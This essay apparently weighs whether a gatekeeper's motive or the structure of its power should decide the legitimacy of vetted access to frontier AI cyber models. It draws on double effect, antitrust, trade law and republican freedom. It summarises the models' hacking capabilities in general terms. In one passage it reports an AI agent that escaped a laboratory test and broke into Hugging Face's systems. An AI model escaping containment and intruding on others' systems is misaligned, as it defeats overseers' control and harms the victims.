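# Whether motive matters when AI access restrictions concentrate capability

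## Access restrictions on frontier AI and the two ways of judging them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers have usually sold access to these models to anyone who opens an account and accepts the terms of use. In 2026 two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began to reserve the capabilities they consider most dangerous, especially the ability to break into computer systems, for organisations and people they had approved. Both give safety as the reason, but people disagree about how much it can justify. A restriction that keeps a dangerous tool from criminals also lets someone decide who else goes without it, and that power may one day pass to a new owner, an insider or a government with other aims.

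An access restriction is any rule or technical measure that limits who may use a model or which of its capabilities they may use. The gatekeeper is whoever can decide who gets or loses access, which for now is mostly the developer.

### Forms of restriction

Developers restrict access in several ways and often combine them. In a staged release, the developer publishes weaker versions of a model first and stronger ones later. Under vetted access, only approved organisations or people may use the model, or its less restricted version. A developer can also sell a model to everyone but run it behind safety classifiers, which are programs that screen requests or answers. The classifiers block those they judge dangerous or send them to a weaker model. Some restrictions exclude people because of the country they live in or the passport they hold. Finally, a developer can let only its own staff use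 a model.

Each of these works only while the developer keeps the withheld model on computers it controls or trusts. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, because its parameters (the numerical values it acquires in training) are public. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) observe in *Position Paper* that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it this way.

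The precedent for the current restrictions is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the full model for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The company instead released a small version, which MIT Technology Review later described as 8% of the full model's size. Larger versions followed in May and August, while four research institutions studied the full model under agreements with OpenAI. The company released the full model in November, and had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

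OpenAI did not expect this restriction to hold for long. It conceded at the outset that other researchers could reproduce the work, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. The delay gave people time to discuss the model and look for ways to detect its output, but it did not give OpenAI lasting exclusive control of the capability.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

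Anthropic's Mythos models went through four of the five forms in under four months, beginning with internal use. The company gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to check that the model would not damage internal systems. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it said it would not make the model generally available.

The reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing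 tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, the software at the core of most servers, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave someone with ordinary user access complete control of the machine.

These claims come from the company that sells the model, so outside tests carry more weight. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and was the first model to do so. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for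 setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones. This finding is narrower than some of the alarm in April suggested, though many organisations run weakly defended systems.

A defender can use the same skills to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Anthropic therefore chose vetted access, through a programme named Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the model, states that partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. A footnote adds that the decision to withhold the model did not follow from any requirement in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk.

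Project Glasswing began with eleven named partners besides Anthropic, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic put the total at roughly 50. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the programme was being extended to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare that the first group had barely covered. Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Demand for places far exceeded supply. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations privately lobbied Anthropic for access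 for two months.

On 9 June, a week after the expansion, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safety classifiers. When these detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would also catch harmless requests. Claude Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic planned a third version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on.

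In April the public had no access to the model. From June the public and the approved partners used the same model, but Anthropic switched on different safeguards for different customers. A gatekeeper with that arrangement can give a capability to one user and take it from another without building or releasing anything new.

Three days later, a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from access. Geography had already affected access before the directive. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), published on 1 June, reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU agency with access. By then the first American partners had been using the model for at least eight weeks.

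In October Anthropic moved the members of Project Glasswing into the highest tier of a standing three-tier scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier with a government identity document. The middle tier is for professional teams that attack systems with the owner's permission to test them. The highest tier covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, admits no more than 25 users per organisation, and requires a joint review by Anthropic and the US government.

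OpenAI runs a comparable programme called Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes three tiers of model at launch, from the general-purpose GPT-5.5 up to versions for approved defenders. OpenAI has since added two tiers, which Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* distinguishes by risk: Blue loosens the safeguards on a general model for authorised security work, and Red offers specialised models for more hazardous research.

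### What it means to concentrate capability

A restriction concentrates capability when it leaves a few people or groups with something useful that others lack and cannot soon obtain. The restriction on GPT-2 hardly fits this definition. The model was of modest use, since it took a few tries to produce passable text, and several groups had built their own versions within six months.

Mythos Preview fits much better. A software company with access could find the holes in its own products before attackers did, while a company without it had to wait for somebody else to report them. The offensive value was at least as large. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could in theory have used the exploits itself. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its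 programme had admitted about 200 by then, or about one in a thousand even if "hundreds of thousands" means only 200,000.

The ratio overstates the exclusion in one respect, because when Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who runs the software benefits, including people outside Project Glasswing. But the project's members decide which code to examine first, and a hospital with its own ageing records system gains nothing from a repair to somebody else's.

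It is harder to say how soon others can obtain the capability. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. At least one rival seems to have been quicker. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports the AI Security Institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, had substantially exceeded the institute's already steep projection for cyber skills, so Anthropic's lead over other developers may have been only weeks or months. But the hospital cannot train a frontier model, and even with two developers keeping separate lists of approved users, it gains access only if one of them approves it. Capability can therefore remain concentrated among approved users even as more developers acquire it, and an open-weight model of equal skill would do more to change that than any number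 of new vetted programmes.

The approved organisations also hold less than they might appear to. They only have permission to use the model, through Anthropic's own service or a cloud provider's. Anthropic can use the model itself and can also end their access.

Kembery and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the dangers of overly restrictive access, and greater risk of harm among the dangers of incautious release. A society may prefer that only a few careful holders have a dangerous tool, and it probably should for a while when the tool is software that can break into banks. Concentrating capability is therefore not by itself an objection to restricting access. The open question is what would make such an arrangement acceptable.

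### Two observers

Suppose two people look back at Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Mythos Preview. Both accept the AI Security Institute's results, and both believe Anthropic withheld the model because it sincerely feared what attackers would do with it, but they still disagree about the restriction.

The first uses intent-based evaluation, judging a restriction mainly by whether the gatekeeper sincerely aims at safety. Motive here means the gatekeeper's reason for imposing the restriction, as distinct from the restriction's design and effects. She argues that somebody had to choose who would get the model first, and that no established procedure existed for choosing. Such decisions depend on judgement, and she thinks the best guide to how a company will use its judgement in future is what it is trying to achieve. She also points out that Anthropic quadrupled the membership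 of Project Glasswing in eight weeks, then put most of the model's abilities on general sale at less than half the earlier price. In her view, a company that wanted exclusivity for its own sake would have had no reason to widen access so quickly.

Her companion prefers structural evaluation, which means judging a restriction by the powers it creates, who could hold them and what checks them, whatever the present motive. He grants her points about sincerity. His concerns are those raised in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI: who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what those denied access can do about it. He finds that under the terms of the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, which it also writes. That clause would stay the same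 if the company changed owners. The programme's growth does not reassure him, because the gatekeeper could hurt every organisation that comes to depend on the model by cutting it off.

They can draw opposite lessons from the fact that Anthropic's own policy did not require it to withhold the model. She sees this as a sign of conscience, because the company gave up revenue it could have earned under its rules. He concludes that the whole arrangement rested on the company's discretion, and that the company uses the same discretion to decide who gets access.

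Different evidence would also change their minds. If internal messages showed that executives had planned to profit from scarcity while citing safety, she would condemn a restriction she had defended the day before. He would think no worse of its design than he already did. Anthropic itself suggested at the launch that an independent third party might eventually be the ideal home for work of this kind. If control of the list passed to such a body, with published criteria and a right of appeal, his main objection would disappear, even if the company had agreed to the change for commercial reasons. She might welcome the new body, or worry that it would be slower and less expert than the people it replaced, but she would not think the restriction had been illegitimate before it took over.

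The two sides may well agree that Anthropic was right not to sell Mythos Preview to the public in April. They disagree about what Anthropic then owed everyone else, and whether good intentions fulfilled any part of that obligation.

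## What a developer's motive tells us and what it leaves out

When people say that a developer restricted a model for good reasons, they may be making any of three claims. They may be judging the people who made the decision, for example by saying that Anthropic's executives acted conscientiously in April 2026 and would deserve less credit if they had only wanted publicity. They may be saying that the decision was permissible partly because of the reason behind it. Or they may be predicting how the company will treat later applicants, rivals and governments. These claims are easy to confuse, and people often treat praise for a company's character as a defence of its policy.

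A developer's motive matters least to the people without access. If a developer refuses to give a hospital its model, the developer's good intentions don't make the hospital any safer. The hospital needs to know whether the developer was entitled to refuse and whether it will reconsider once the danger has lessened.

### Why motive seems a good guide

The case for evaluating a gatekeeper by its intent rests on its need to use judgement, which published criteria would not remove. A gatekeeper will always receive applications that its rules do not settle, such as those from a security firm whose largest client is a foreign ministry or a university laboratory whose head used to work for a rival developer. Motive is also among the few things an observer can consider at the start. In April, for example, nobody could examine the effects of withholding Mythos Preview, because there had not been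 time for any.

An observer who knows the motive also knows what to expect next. A gatekeeper that restricts a model only because it is dangerous should lift the limits as the danger falls, for example once defenders have repaired the flaws the model can find. It should admit a rival that meets the safety conditions, since attackers threaten the rival's computers too. It should refuse improper requests, such as one from an investor who wants a competitor's application delayed. A gatekeeper that values exclusivity for its own sake has reason to do the opposite in each case.

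Some people go further and hold that a good motive helps to make the restriction itself acceptable.

### Whether intention makes an act permissible

Two developers could withhold equally dangerous models, admit the same partners and set the same terms for different reasons. One might fear attackers, while the other might know that companies pay more for something their competitors cannot buy. Many people would say that only the second developer wrongs those it excludes, although the excluded lose the same thing in both cases.

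The doctrine of double effect supports that reaction. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he aims to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the modern version holds that someone may sometimes cause a grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The usual example compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. The other bombs civilians to break the enemy's resolve. Defenders of the doctrine hold that only the first pilot acts permissibly, even if both kill the same number of people.

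The philosopher Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, objected that the doctrine would give very strange advice. She imagines a pilot ordered to bomb a town containing both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, who asks whether he may. If the doctrine is right, the answer depends on what he would be aiming at, so he must examine his own intentions to find out. Thomson doubts that anyone can really think he should decide this way. The factory, the hospital and the stakes of the war stay the same whatever he intends.

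Her other example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he believes is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he may give it to her, because she needs it to live. A defender of intention could say that Alfred may give his wife the stuff but may not give it to her to kill her. But if Alfred gives it to her at all, he will give it to her to kill her. Some people hold that forbidding him to give it for that reason therefore amounts to forbidding him to give it at all, in which case his wife dies. Thomson takes no side on that, but insists that any acceptable view must let him give her the cure. Alfred would be gravely at fault, but his act would not be wrong. She concludes that the intention behind an act bears only on how far someone is at fault, not on whether he may do it.

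Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, likewise distinguished whether an act is permissible from how we should assess the person's reasons for it. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, a review of the book, illustrates the difference with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but not for the reasons that make it a moral demand. Similarly, if releasing Mythos Preview would have let criminals break into banks, a developer that withheld it only for the publicity would still have done the right thing.

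Defenders of double effect can fairly reply that nearly everyone believes terrorism is wrong even where an act of war that kills as many people is permissible, so anyone who denies that intention matters must find another explanation. Thomson is attracted to one from the political theorist Michael Walzer, who held that terror bombing is wrong because armies do not need it for any acceptable purpose. She admits that this leaves open whether terror bombing might be permissible if an army did need it, which many people will find hard to accept.

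Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, revised the doctrine of double effect to answer its critics. He distinguished harm to people whom someone deliberately involves in a plan that needs their involvement from harm to people who play no part in the plan. He argued that the first kind, even when the planner doesn't want the harm itself, can be justified only by a larger benefit, because it presumes that other people are available for one's purposes. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless later defended a similar secular doctrine in *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014).

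Quinn's version separates the two developers quite well. The developer selling scarcity needs its excluded customers, because its partners pay for those customers' lack of access. The developer that fears attackers gains nothing from excluding the hospital and would gladly admit it if vetting were quick and reliable. But Thomson doubts that using people is generally worse than ignoring them. She imagines a track worker who saves himself from a train by shoving a colleague in front of it, and another who saves himself by crushing a colleague in the only alcove. Only the first worker uses his colleague, but she finds both acts equally bad. By the same reasoning, a developer that never considers the hospital shows it no more respect than one that profits from keeping it out.

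Aims are also hard to distinguish from side effects here. A list of approved users excludes everyone else by design, so a developer that adopts one arguably intends to exclude the hospital along with the attackers. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, which arises when a harm is so closely connected to the chosen means that it is hard to say whether the agent intends it or only foresees it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged.

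This dispute matters much less for access restrictions than one might expect, because even double effect does not let a good motive justify a harm on its own. The good must be proportionate to the harm, and the agent must look for less harmful alternatives. A doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he aims only to relieve the pain. Walzer added that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. A gatekeeper that followed his advice would pay for faster vetting and admit low-risk applicants, even at some disadvantage to itself. Outsiders can look into this without knowing what any executive wanted. If Quinn is right, a bad motive may raise the benefit needed to justify a restriction. Even with a good motive, the gatekeeper must still show that the restriction is proportionate and no wider than it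 needs to be.

### What a motive predicts

Thomson's examples involve single acts, so they don't show how motive matters most. Suppose Alfred, after giving his wife the cure, will be in charge of her medicine for the next year. It is still permissible for him to give her today's dose, but nobody who knew what he wanted would leave him in charge. Scanlon accepts that an intention can affect whether an act is permissible when the intention affects what is likely to follow. For example, a man who breaks a promise in order to hurt a friend gives the friend reason to expect worse.

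Running a vetted-access programme involves repeated decisions rather than a single act. The gatekeeper keeps admitting, refusing and removing users, and its aims matter each time. The argument for considering motive is therefore strong here, provided we can find out what those aims are.

Anthropic's conduct offers some evidence about its motive. It widened access quickly after April. Its first partners included Google, which builds competing models but is also a large investor in Anthropic. As for refusing requests, Anthropic tried to impose ethical limits on the Pentagon's use of its technology, and the Trump administration took a dislike to the company afterwards, according to a July 2026 column in Business Standard.

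How much a developer's conduct proves about its motive depends on how differently a less sincere developer would have behaved. Suppose an observer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to care mainly about safety or mainly about profit. She guesses that a safety-minded developer would have a 90% chance of widening access within a few months, and a profit-minded one a 60% chance, since more customers bring in more money. If the developer does widen access, the chance that it is safety-minded rises only from 50% to 60%, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6). Now suppose the developer instead turns down a lucrative but improper request, which she would expect from 50% of safety-minded developers and 10% of profit-minded ones. The chance then rises from 50% to about 83%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why giving up revenue is much better evidence of a developer's sincerity than doing something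 that is also profitable.

Costly tests are rare, however, because motives are usually mixed. Anthropic's limit on copying Claude Fable 5's abilities into a competing model, for example, has both a safety reason, since a copy might lack the safeguards, and a commercial one, since a copy would take away customers. While both reasons favour the same limit, even Anthropic's executives may not know which weighs more with them. The answer would start to matter if a rival published an equally capable open-weight model, because the limit would then protect only revenue. Good behaviour before that point is weak evidence of how the company would behave afterwards, because being sincere about safety costs it little revenue until then.

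Outsiders also struggle to verify a motive. They see the announcement but rarely the argument that preceded it, and people in a company may back the same decision for different reasons. The Business Standard column shows how little a restriction alone reveals about motive. Its author considers whether the US order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June reflected a real security concern or was meant to pressure the company, and adds that it was excellent marketing for Anthropic either way. He believes that most trade restrictions imposed in the name of security have really been economic nationalism. But he thinks it may be too soon to assume the same of AI restrictions, because China is considering limits on its own best models even though exporting cheap ones has extended its economic power. Like the observer with her odds, he looks for conduct against the actor's interest.

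Observers can also be biased when they judge intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A critic who thinks the hospital should have access will therefore tend to see its exclusion as part of the plan, while a supporter of the programme may call it a regrettable side effect.

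Even when someone has verified the motive behind a restriction, the people who hold that motive can resign or sell their shares while the software and the list of approved users remain. The longer the restriction lasts, the less we can learn about it from the sincerity of the people who created it.

Pravin Kaushal, an Indian entrepreneur, does not believe that Anthropic has acted in bad faith, but he writes in The Wire that "sincerity and structural advantage coexist very comfortably". He therefore proposes to judge safety rules by who ends up bearing the burden of them. Courts have long judged restrictions on trade in a similar way.

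### Intent in antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids companies to suppress competition, and companies accused of it often offer a respectable reason. The classic American discussion of such reasons is in the Supreme Court's *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918).

The Chicago Board of Trade, which had 1,600 members, ran the world's leading grain market. In 1906 it adopted a rule about grain that was still on its way to the city. After the Call, a short afternoon session that was usually over by two o'clock, members could bid for such grain only at the session's closing price until trading opened at 9.30 the next morning. The government sued, arguing that powerful traders were fixing prices. The Board replied that it wanted to limit members' working hours and to break a monopoly that four or five warehouse owners had acquired in this part of the trade. The trial court struck this explanation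 from the record.

The Supreme Court held that the trial court should have considered it. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that every rule of trade restrains somebody, so the test was whether a restraint merely regulates competition, and perhaps promotes it, or suppresses it. A court should look at the business before and after the restraint, and at the restraint's nature, effects, history and purpose. A good intention would not save an objectionable rule, but knowing the purpose could help a court "to interpret facts and to predict consequences".

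The Board won, but it did not need its good purpose to win. The Supreme Court thought the evidence already admitted showed that the rule was reasonable, so it did not send the case back for a new trial with the missing evidence. The rule covered a small part of the grain for a small part of the day. Country dealers could sell in other cities, such as St. Louis or Omaha, and general prices hardly moved. The rule had also drawn private bidding into a public session and spread the business among many more merchants.

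In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington applied Brandeis's principle to Microsoft, which had far more power over its market. Microsoft licensed Windows to computer makers on condition that they not remove its icons, alter the sequence that ran when a customer first switched on the machine, or otherwise change the desktop. The government argued that these terms kept the rival web browser Netscape Navigator off new computers.

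The judges required the government to show first that a licence term harmed competition. If Microsoft then offered a justification that was more than a pretext, the government had to rebut it or show that the harm outweighed the benefit. The judges focused on the effect of Microsoft's conduct and considered intent only where it helped them understand the likely effect, so wanting to beat Netscape was not an offence. They quoted Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, on the importance of winning browser share, and used his words to explain what the licence terms achieved.

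Microsoft had to defend its terms one at a time. It claimed that they kept Windows stable and consistent, but its only support was one of its own documents, and the court did not accept the claim. The court upheld only the term that stopped computer makers from installing automatically launching programs that kept customers from ever seeing the Windows desktop. The judges considered such programs a drastic alteration of Microsoft's work and found that banning them did little damage to competition. The licence therefore contained both lawful and unlawful terms, although the same company had written them all, presumably with the same ambitions.

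### Purpose and application in trade law

International trade law gives even less weight to the motive behind a restriction. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which heard appeals in disputes between members, explained why in Japan–Alcoholic Beverages II (1996). Japan taxed shochu, a spirit that came almost entirely from domestic producers, less heavily than whisky, brandy and other imported drinks. The WTO treaty bars a country from taxing competing foreign products more heavily in a way that protects its own producers.

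The Appellate Body ruled that if a tax protects domestic producers, it makes no difference whether any legislator wanted it to, so judges don't need to sort through and weigh legislators' many reasons. They can usually find the protection in "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure" of the measure, and a large enough gap between tax rates may be sufficient evidence. They should also consider how measures work together. In Japan, high import duties kept out foreign shochu, and the liquor tax put other foreign spirits at a disadvantage. Together, these measures isolated Japanese shochu from foreign competition.

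US–Shrimp (1998) is the more useful case for access restrictions, because the United States had a legitimate aim and still lost. American law banned imports of shrimp caught with equipment that could harm sea turtles. Countries where shrimp fishing endangered turtles could keep exporting if they required their boats to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape the nets. The WTO Appellate Body found the ban reasonably related to conservation. The ban exempted farmed shrimp and shrimp from waters where turtles do not normally live, and the United States imposed similar requirements on its own boats.

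The United States argued that its conservation goal also justified any differences in how it treated exporting countries. The Appellate Body rejected this argument. Under a separate part of the treaty, a country must not apply such a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail. Its legitimate goal helped the United States show that it could have a ban of this kind, but could not also excuse how officials applied it. According to Quimbee's case brief, *United States—Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products*, the United States lost on this point because it had required exporting countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. A country that protected turtles equally well by other means could have lost its American market.

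### Applying both approaches to a vetted-access programme

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved users cyber capabilities that the public cannot use. An antitrust court would begin with the program's effect on trade. Security companies compete to find flaws in their clients' systems, and an approved company can probably find more flaws than an unapproved one.

The court would then ask, as Brandeis did, how much business the restriction affects. Kaushal reports that Anthropic tells users in its documentation to expect high rates of diversion on security work, so for a firm that tests networks all day, the restriction may cover much of the working day. The average over all sessions hides this effect, because Anthropic's classifiers intervene so rarely overall that the restriction looks as slight as the Chicago rule. The court would also count the alternatives, as Brandeis counted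 the other grain markets. OpenAI has a similar programme, and some open models are good enough for real defensive work. Kaushal notes that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used an open model to defend itself in July after an AI agent escaped from a rival laboratory's test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Anthropic would have to justify each of its terms separately, as Microsoft did, because a general appeal to safety would not justify them all, just as a general appeal to stability did not justify all of Microsoft's. The cap on users per organisation in the highest tier has an obvious safety purpose, since every extra account is one more that criminals could steal. Keeping records of how customers use the model helps to detect misuse. But Kaushal reports that Anthropic now keeps them for thirty days even for business customers who had negotiated that it would keep none, and Anthropic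 would need to show why those customers could not have an exception. The clause that lets Anthropic narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion is easy to defend in an emergency, but harder to defend for routine decisions, when there is time to give reasons and hear a reply.

A trade panel would probably approve of the programme's basic design, because the checks become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. It would examine more closely how Anthropic and the US government apply it. Two firms that do the same work with equally good security should have the same chance of admission, whether they are in Virginia or Pune. The panel would also ask whether applicants can meet the safety conditions in different ways. Anthropic can reasonably require a hospital to protect its access from theft. If it required the hospital to have its own security department, as a large bank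 does, it would repeat the US mistake in the shrimp dispute, because a hospital that hired a trusted contractor might be just as safe.

The analogy fails in several places, most basically because those denied access have no comparable right. WTO members promised each other equal treatment, so a country that restricts trade to protect turtles needs an exception to a duty it has accepted. No developer has made such a promise to hospitals or security firms. Antitrust law imposes duties on developers, but it protects competition and generally leaves companies free to choose their customers. Anthropic and OpenAI could compete fiercely for the same large clients while both turned the hospital away.

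Outsiders also know far less about an access programme than trade judges know about a tax. Anyone could compare Japan's public tax rates, but applicants cannot see where Anthropic has set its classifiers or why it refused somebody else. Kaushal suggests that India's planned AI Safety Institute should make developers publish how often their classifiers block harmless requests, and that the government should buy only from those that do. Without such information, outsiders cannot judge a restriction by its structure.

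Some grain merchants would have lost money if the Supreme Court had wrongly struck down the Chicago rule, but a court that wrongly forced a developer to release a dangerous model might also let criminals use it before anyone could reverse the order. The benefits of caution are hard to prove as well, because there is no record of the attacks it prevents. A court would therefore be asking too much if it demanded full proof in the first weeks. Credible outside tests of the danger, such as those the AI Security Institute ran on Mythos Preview, seem a fairer standard for a temporary limit.

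Finally, both bodies of law deal mainly with what a restriction does or will probably do. If Anthropic never abuses its right to withdraw access, an antitrust court would find no harm to competition and a trade panel would find no discrimination, but Anthropic's partners would still know that it could cut them off.

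## The argument that unused power over access still matters

People who judge access restrictions by their structure would object to Anthropic's power to cut off its partners even if it never did so without good cause. Their argument has four steps:

1. An access restriction gives the gatekeeper the power to exclude people from a capability.
2. This power can outlast the gatekeeper's motive for creating it.
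3. The people whom the gatekeeper can exclude have no way to check how it uses the power.
4. The power therefore needs a justification and limits, even while the gatekeeper uses it well.

The first step is nearly true by definition, although any developer that runs a model on its own computers can already turn customers away. A restriction adds ways to do this selectively, such as identity checks and different safeguards for different customers. This power matters only if the capability is worth having, and few people lost anything they needed when OpenAI withheld GPT-2.

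The third step is a factual claim that may be only partly true. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it told users when it diverted their requests to the weaker model, unless it suspected them of copying Fable 5's abilities. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), researchers were shocked, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Users therefore had some influence, but only by complaining, and Anthropic decided whether to respond.

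Even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion follows only if there is something wrong with power that nobody misuses. One answer, the argument from domination, is that anyone who holds unchecked power over other people already wrongs them. The argument from later abuse rests on the weaker claim that somebody may misuse the power in future. Only the argument from later abuse depends on the second step, because the argument from domination would apply even to a gatekeeper whose motives never changed.

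### Domination and the kindly master

In republican political theory, which defines freedom as independence from a master, domination means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that person uses it. The philosopher Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, gives the example of a slave whose kindly master lets her do as she likes. Nobody interferes with her, but Pettit concludes that she is unfree because she depends on her master's permission, which he could withdraw at any time. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, repeats that slaves lacked freedom however much latitude their masters gave them.

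Pettit builds on an older dispute. Thomas Hobbes thought that people are unfree only when something stops them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Berlin thought that freedom requires all doors to be open, including those we don't want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut them at will.

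In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the political theorist Frank Lovett describes a slave who gradually learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, so that the master interferes with him less and less. If freedom were only the absence of interference, the slave would be getting freer, which Lovett finds hard to believe. A security firm could treat a gatekeeper in the same way, learning which phrases set off the classifiers, which clients the reviewers dislike and when to keep a criticism to itself. The firm would get better service, but it would be just as dependent on the gatekeeper.

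Pettit also applies his account to companies, such as an employer that can dismiss its staff at will. He adds that people with power may even wish they did not have it. Anthropic deserves credit for suggesting that an independent body might one day take over work like Project Glasswing, but until that happens, its partners remain dependent on Anthropic.

Republican theorists accept some forms of power, even some that involve discretion. Lovett gives the example of the Federal Reserve, which Congress allows to use its own judgement. He thinks this does not reduce citizens' freedom as long as the bank is accountable for how it pursues publicly known goals. In another example, which he borrows from Pettit, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob does not dominate her, because he can frustrate her only on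 terms she set herself.

Republican theorists disagree about who has to control a power to make it harmless. Some think effective rules known to everyone are enough, while others want the people affected to control it, directly or through representatives. A gatekeeper could meet the first standard by publishing criteria that somebody else enforces. To meet the second, it would have to give a say to the hospitals and security firms that apply for access.

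The comparison with slavery is weaker for applicants than for existing users. A master can take away what a slave already enjoys, whereas a developer that turns down a hospital leaves it as it was. Pettit lists three ways to interfere with someone's options: removing an option, penalizing it, or misleading the person about it. Refusing an applicant does not fit easily into that list. Cutting off a firm that has built its business around a model clearly removes an option, and when Anthropic weakened its answers without telling users, it misled them about what they were getting. The argument from domination is therefore stronger for existing users, although applicants often have the larger grievance.

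Pettit also would protect only choices that everyone can make at the same time without spoiling them for others. He doesn't think anyone should be free to drive on whichever side of the road they like. Everyone could use a frontier model to find the holes in their own computers, but not everyone could be free to use one to break into other people's. A convinced republican could thus accept an approved list for attack tools and still object if it kept a hospital from testing its own records system. In practice, it is hard to restrict one use without the other, because the attacker and the hospital need much the same skill from the model.

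### Whether only the probability of interference counts

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the view that freedom is the absence of interference. They accept that unused power can make people less free, but only to the extent that somebody is likely to use it.

*Social Power and Negative Freedom* (Carter, 2007) explains how unused power can reduce freedom. A bandit who demands your money or your life leaves you able to keep the money and able to walk away, but not to do both. Carter therefore measures how free someone is by counting the combinations of actions open to them, not just the single actions, and discounts each combination by the chance that somebody would prevent it. Similarly, a security firm can keep its access to a model or publicly criticize the developer's safety record, but it might not be able to do both. If there is a 10% chance that the developer would cut off its access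 in response, Carter would discount the combination by 10%. The firm loses no freedom if the developer is certain never to retaliate.

On this account, the argument from domination adds nothing to the argument from later abuse. The account also makes interference with a slave a matter of likelihood and contingent fact, as Goldwater notes Carter and Kramer concede. Pettit does not think this adequately explains why the slave is unfree.

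Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer that probability matters to them too. They ask how likely a powerful person would be to succeed in interfering if he wanted to, regardless of how likely he is to want to. Suppose one gatekeeper has a 1% chance of wanting to punish a critic and nothing to stop it, while another has a 10% chance of wanting to, but an independent appeal panel would block nine attempts in ten. The critic's risk is 1% either way, so by Carter's measure the two gatekeepers' customers are equally free. Lovett and Pettit would say the customers with the appeal panel are much freer, because less depends on what the gatekeeper wants.

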